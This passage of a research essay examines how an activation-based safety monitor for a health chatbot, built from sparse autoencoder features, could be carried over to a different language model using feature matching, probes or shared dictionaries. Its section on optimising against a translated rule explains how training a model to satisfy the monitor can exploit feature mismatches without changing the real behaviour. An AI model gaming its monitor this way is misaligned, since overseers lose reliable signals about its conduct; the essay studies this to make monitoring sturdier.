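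and the same with the two ontologies swapped. The first condition means that the agent can translate a new state into the old ontology, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and get about the same answer as the new ontology gives directly. A search adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and mapped the new middle position to each of the two old interior positions with a probability of about one half. The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as it should be.

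The ends are easy to match because the agent can see them. If the goal were to stand in the third of the four old positions, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth new position and about 0.5 to the middle one, a compromise between two readings of the goal.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It needs a finite list of states and the same sensors and actions in both ontologies, and the computation becomes impractical for large ontologies.

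### The same construction with features

For language models, lists of feature activations can take the place of states. Let *a* be the activations of model A's features on some text, *b* those of model B's, and $S_A$ a score that depends on *a*. If φ predicts *a* from *b*, the score for model B is

$$S_B(b) = S_A(\varphi(b))$$

Text corresponds to de Blanc's sensors, since both models can read the same passages. The matching methods mostly check less than he requires. Correlating activations tests whether two features detect the same things, but his first condition also concerns what happens next. Comparing the effects of ablations comes closer to testing that.

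To apply this to the rule, recall that it flags an answer if *m* > 2 and min(*u*, *c*) < 1, where *m*, *u* and *c* are the highest activations of medical advice, expressed uncertainty and a request for consent. Suppose the engineers find the following in model B:

- The uncertainty feature has one clean match, which is always five times as strong. They divide its activation by 5.
- Medical advice splits into four features, for dosage, diagnosis, treatment and prevention. After rescaling, the four activations add up to the old one on every token.
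- The consent feature has no counterpart.

To handle the split, the engineers must add the four features' activations on each token before taking the highest total in the answer. If they instead added each feature's highest activation, an answer with dosage at 1.2 in one sentence and diagnosis at 1.2 in another would reach 2.4 and exceed the threshold of 2, even though no token's total is above 1.2.

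For the missing feature they could set *c* to zero or drop it from the rule. The table shows what happens to four answers.

| Answer | *m*, *u*, *c* | Original rule | *c* set to zero | *c* dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with uncertainty and a request for consent | 3, 2, 2 | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Advice with uncertainty only | 3, 2, 0 | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| Advice with a request for consent only | 3, 0, 2 | Flag | Flag | Flag |
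| No medical advice | 0, 0, 0 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Setting *c* to zero makes the rule flag all medical advice, however careful, and dropping *c* stops it from enforcing consent. One missing feature therefore breaks the rule either way, even though the other two translate perfectly.

### How errors accumulate

The odds calculated earlier for a three-feature rule get worse for longer rules. If each of ten features independently has a working counterpart with probability *p*, the chance of keeping all ten is *p*¹⁰, which is about 0.03 when *p* is 0.7 and 0.60 when *p* is 0.95. To have a 90% chance of keeping all ten, the engineers would need *p* to be about 0.99.

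The calculation assumes the features succeed or fail independently, which may be wrong. Without that assumption, the chance of keeping all ten could be anywhere from 0 to 0.70 when *p* is 0.7, and from 0.50 to 0.95 when *p* is 0.95. Failures probably tend to occur together, because a poor alignment of the two models' tokens would damage every match at once. If 95% of features match in half of all model pairs and 45% match in the other half, the average is still 0.7, but the chance of keeping all ten rises from 0.03 to 0.30, nearly all of it from the better-matched pairs.

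The calculation also gives every feature the same probability of surviving. That is false at least for retrained SAEs of one model, where Gerasimov and colleagues found that most features reappear either in nearly every run or in almost none. Unequal rates alone don't help someone who picks features at random. If 70% of features always survive and the rest never do, ten random features will all survive only 3% of the time. But an author who can tell the two kinds apart can write the rule using only features that survive.

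That is a good reply to the calculation if the concepts in the rule have stable features. A health service can't replace consent with a more stable concept, but it could use backups. If each concept has two possible counterparts that fail independently, and each works with probability 0.7, the chance that at least one works is 0.91. The chance that all ten concepts have a working counterpart is 0.91¹⁰, or about 0.39. The engineers would still have to know which of the two works for each concept.

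### Five anchors for a rule

To re-anchor the rule, the engineers must decide what should stay fixed when the model changes. The methods described so far and ordinary classifiers give them five options.

| Anchor | What each term of the rule refers to | What the engineers need for model B |
|---|---|---|
| Single match | The most similar feature in model B | An SAE and a matching |
| Seed-stable feature | The same, but only for features that survive retraining | An SAE, a matching and several retrained SAEs |
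| Group or subspace | Several of model B's features, or the directions they span | An SAE and a way to find the group |
| Frozen shared dictionary | A feature number that all models use | A new encoder and decoder |
| Labelled examples | Texts that do or don't show the concept | A new probe |

Single matches work best when the two models are closely related, and engineers can sometimes keep the old SAE. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, applied SAEs trained on base models to fine-tuned versions of those models. For Mistral 7B and a version fine-tuned on mathematics, feature activations in the two models had an average correlation of 0.958. For Gemma 2B and a version fine-tuned to write Python code, the average was only 0.39, and the SAE's explained variance fell to −10.27, far worse than always predicting the average vector.

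Comparing the models' activation vectors, which takes little compute, would have predicted the difference. The average cosine similarity was 0.96 for the two Mistral models and 0.67 for the Gemma models. But the project used only text from the SAEs' original training data, so even the Mistral result doesn't show how the features behave on mathematics. For independently trained models, complex features such as those in the health service's rule usually correlate only moderately with their best matches.

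An author can identify many seed-stable features in advance, which is an advantage. Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from their labels alone. When they matched features between neighbouring layers of GPT-2, most matches involved stable features, so stability predicts survival under at least one change other than the seed. Nobody has shown that it predicts survival in a different model, and model B may lack a concept that every SAE for model A finds. Stable features also don't necessarily have stable effects, since many strongly matched features failed Li's ablation test.

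### Groups and shared dictionaries

A group of features can carry information that no single feature captures. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts protein structure. A probe trained on the model's activations detected strands, one type of structure, with an F1 score of 0.82, while the best single SAE feature reached 0.51. But a probe trained on all the SAE's features recovered about 97% of the first probe's performance in the main part of the model and about 82% in a later part.

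Larger groups of features aren't always better on unfamiliar text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. Using more features improved accuracy on the kind of question used in the search, but on other kinds the groups did no better than the best single feature.

A subspace also leaves part of the rule undefined. Suppose expressed uncertainty and measurement error lie in the same plane in model B. The engineers can narrow their search by finding the plane, but the rule requires a particular direction within it, and they would need examples to choose one.

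With a frozen shared dictionary, engineers don't have to repeat the matching for each new model. For the six specific concepts that Ognev and colleagues confirmed, activations from models attached to the dictionary correlated with those from the original models at 0.64 to 0.99.

Finding the right feature number is harder, since a search that began with 13 families of concepts from earlier research left only those six. An author who needs a particular concept may therefore find no usable feature for it, and even a usable feature may affect the output differently in different models.

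### Labelled examples and a new probe

The last option replaces the features with new probes trained on model B's activations. The engineers collect answers that do and don't ask for consent, run them through model B, and train a probe to tell them apart. They do the same for medical advice and uncertainty, and the three probe scores take the place of *m*, *u* and *c*. The rule's logic stays the same, but the examples now define its terms. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed something similar for agents that learn their own model of the environment. The designers of such an agent specify the objects that matter, and its utility function applies to whatever in the learned model fits the specification.

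The best evidence on using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features comes from concept detection. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. To avoid picking winners after the fact, it simulated a practitioner who chooses a method by its validation score, with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than without the SAE option. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

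Improvements to SAEs haven't closed the gap with probes so far. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a new design that clearly beats earlier SAEs on one benchmark but improves only marginally on the same 113 tasks. The gap also appears in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data with known features, so faulty labels don't explain it. Probes for the most common features had an average F1 score of 0.974 there, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, so the advantage of probes may not extend to changing a model's behaviour.

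Probes may not need many labels. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using one to ten positive examples. They measured AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because they learned the language model's style.

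Larger models in the Qwen3 family often needed fewer examples, which is encouraging for moving a rule to a larger model. But spam is a simple concept, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples that the model itself answered correctly. A concept that model B barely represents would be harder to detect.

A probe's main weakness is that it may detect something the model doesn't use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads Gemma 2 9B's activations to tell whether a statement is true. They ranked SAE features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's "true" or "false" answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Ablating 16 features that were near the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers. Ablating 16 that mattered only to the probe changed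 6%, and ablating 16 random features changed 1%.

A good consent probe is enough to flag answers for a reviewer, but steering model B along the probe's direction may not make it ask for consent. The probe is also limited by the examples it was trained on. SAE features can suggest distinctions missing from the labels, so the engineers might use features to find what the rule should cover, then define the rule with examples.

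### What no dictionary captures

Four of the five anchors depend on a dictionary, and the dictionary's reconstruction leaves out part of every activation vector. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2024) found that about half of this missing part could be predicted linearly from the original activation vector. The other half seems to contain fewer features that a larger SAE might still learn.

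Larger SAEs mostly failed in the same contexts as smaller ones, so a bigger dictionary may not help where it matters most for a rule. A more specialised dictionary might help, since *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on text from one domain explain about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's general ones. The health service could train a dictionary on medical conversations, but it would then have to find its three features again in it.

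A probe reads the full activation vector, so it can use information that the dictionary leaves out. This can make a large difference in other kinds of model too. On a set of images, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 score of about 0.998 for a linear classifier, 0.897 for the best combination of TopK features and 0.752 for the best combination of ReLU features. The classifier had more supervision than the feature combinations, so the comparison exaggerates how much information the dictionaries lost.

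### When a translation is guaranteed to exist

All of these anchors assume that model B represents the concept in some form. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* when this must be true. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

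Their answer involves two conditions on a latent Λ:

- *Mediation*: once you know Λ, learning $X_1$ tells you nothing more about $X_2$. The latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common.
- *Redundancy*: you can work out Λ from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Temperature is an example. You can measure it from any sizeable chunk of gas in a container, and once you know it, the detailed states of two distant chunks are independent.

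The theorem assumes that both agents' latents satisfy mediation. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers is also redundant. Redundancy is enough because $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine Alice's latent, so it is something the two parts have in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine hers too. Redundancy is also necessary because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, and Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if each part alone determines it.

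The result also holds approximately. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measure how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one part, both in bits. Then the uncertainty about her latent that remains once you know his is at most

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

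Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because they are independent once the bias is known. Whether most flips in the first batch were heads is nearly redundant, since the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether most of those flips were heads.

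The health service's concepts differ in how well they fit these conditions. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two halves of a chatbot's answer, either half will usually reveal that the answer is about medicine. But a request for consent may take up only one sentence in one half. If 10% of answers contain such a request and the other half gives no hint of it, the full initial uncertainty of about 0.47 bits remains. The bound then doesn't guarantee that the concept of consent will translate well, though it might.

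Wentworth and Lorell don't test whether SAE features meet their conditions, and there are reasons to doubt that most do. SAE training rewards a feature for helping to reconstruct one activation vector at a time, not for being recoverable from several parts of a text. A feature for a comma, for example, depends on a single token. A single feature is also unlikely to account for everything two passages have in common, although a whole dictionary might come closer. Finally, two language models don't make exactly the same predictions.

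Even where the guarantee applies, it ensures only that some function exists. That function might be nonlinear and use all of Bob's latents, and someone still has to find it.

Researchers could test the redundancy condition fairly easily by splitting documents in half and measuring how well each half predicts a feature's highest activation in the whole document. If features that pass also match better across models, specification writers could use this test to choose features for their rules without training a second SAE.

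### Unusual inputs

Feature matches that look good on ordinary text may fail on the inputs a monitor is meant to catch. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight tasks with altered inputs, such as text in another language, and found that probes built on SAE features often did worse than ordinary probes.

Ordinary probes are not a reliable alternative, however. On questions similar to the training data, Heindrich and colleagues' probes were about 90% accurate and the best SAE features about 80%. On other kinds of question, the accuracy of both varied widely. A probe did poorly at recognising when a question about a celebrity was unanswerable because the model didn't know the person, while some SAE features did well. There were also good features for several of the other kinds of question, but the search on the original data had not picked them.

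New combinations of familiar concepts also cause failures. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trained linear probes and SAEs on data in which concepts 1 and 2 occurred together, as did 2 and 3. Both methods failed when tested on 1 and 3 together. When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a boundary that is straight in terms of the concepts can be curved in terms of the activations, and the training combinations may not reveal the curve. The health service's rule has to catch advice that asks for consent but expresses no uncertainty. If the engineers' sample never contains this combination, their probes and matches may fail on it.

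One reply is to detect unusual inputs and send them to a person. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that SAE-based measures can show how unusual an input is for a language model. This would limit the damage, but detecting an unusual input doesn't show whether the answer breaks the rule, and the detector depends on a dictionary trained on ordinary text.

Readable features offer another partial remedy, because people can remove those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task. Keeping only the top one raised AUC on two of the altered tasks, by 0.02 and 0.05. The most direct remedy is to include rare and awkward cases when testing the translated rule, although nobody can list them all in advance.

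### Optimising against a translated rule

A rule that works as a monitor may stop working once someone trains a model to satisfy it. Suppose the health service trains model B to raise its matched uncertainty feature whenever it gives medical advice. Call the activation of that feature *b* and the activation of model A's original feature *a*. With both scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.74, close to the average that Wang and colleagues found in one comparison,

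$$b = 0.74\,a + 0.67\,e$$

where *e* stands for everything else that affects *b*. Training can raise *b* through either term. If changes in *a* and *e* are equally difficult, and the difficulty grows with the square of the change, the cheapest way to raise *b* gets 55% of the increase from *a*. If changing *a* is four times as difficult, only 23% comes from *a*. The rest of the increase satisfies the translated rule without making the answer any more uncertain in the original sense.

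No study has measured this directly for matched features, but the results of Tiwari and colleagues suggest that such loopholes exist. Ablating the features that mattered only to their truth probe moved the probe's reading by 24%, while ablating the features that also mattered to the model moved it by 5%. Yet the first ablation changed fewer than half as many answers as the second. Training a model to change the probe's reading could therefore work largely through features that have little effect on the model's answers. These were deliberate ablations, so they don't show that training would have this result.

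The simplest solution is to use the translated rule only for monitoring, not for training. But if the health service tries twenty versions of model B and deploys the one with the fewest flags, it is still selecting partly for mismatch, though much more weakly than training would. The health service could also keep a second detector, such as a probe trained on separate examples, out of both training and selection. If flags from the translated rule fall while flags from the second detector don't, model B has probably learned to exploit the mismatch. This check fails if both detectors miss the same cases.

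De Blanc's agent is the hardest case because any error in translating its utility function becomes part of the goal it pursues with all its abilities.

### What a full test would involve

None of the feature-matching studies discussed so far has translated a complete rule with several features into another model and compared its verdicts in the two models. They measure reconstruction, correlations, labels or the effects of single features. A direct test would be feasible with existing models and dictionaries.

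Researchers could ask people who haven't seen any matching results to write, say, 50 rules with three features and 50 with ten, using different combinations of "and", "or" and "not". This would keep the rule writers from favouring concepts that happen to match well. The researchers would then translate every rule with each of the five anchors, give each method the same number of labelled examples for setting its thresholds, and finalise the translated rules and thresholds before testing.

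Both models should read the same texts, so that differences in their verdicts come from the translation and not from what each model writes. People should also label the texts, because if model A's rule misses half of the answers that lack a request for consent, a perfect translation will miss them too. Because most answers won't break a rule, the researchers should report missed violations and false alarms separately. If 5% of answers break the rule, a translation that never flags anything agrees with the correct verdict 95% of the time.

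Three comparisons would help interpret the results. Translating the rules into a second dictionary for model A would give a baseline for differences caused by the dictionary's random seed. Training one probe directly on the final verdicts would show whether the separate concepts are worth keeping. Giving a language model each answer and the rule in plain English would show whether the engineers need the activations at all.

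The ten-feature rules would also test the independence assumption. With each feature working 70% of the time, one or two of the 50 rules should keep all their features if failures are independent, compared with about 15 on average in the earlier example with easy and hard model pairs. Failures in that example depend on the model pair, so the researchers would need to test many pairs, including some from different developers.

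Researchers could then repeat the test on rare cases and new combinations of concepts. Finally, they could train model B to satisfy each translated rule and have people judge whether its answers improved.
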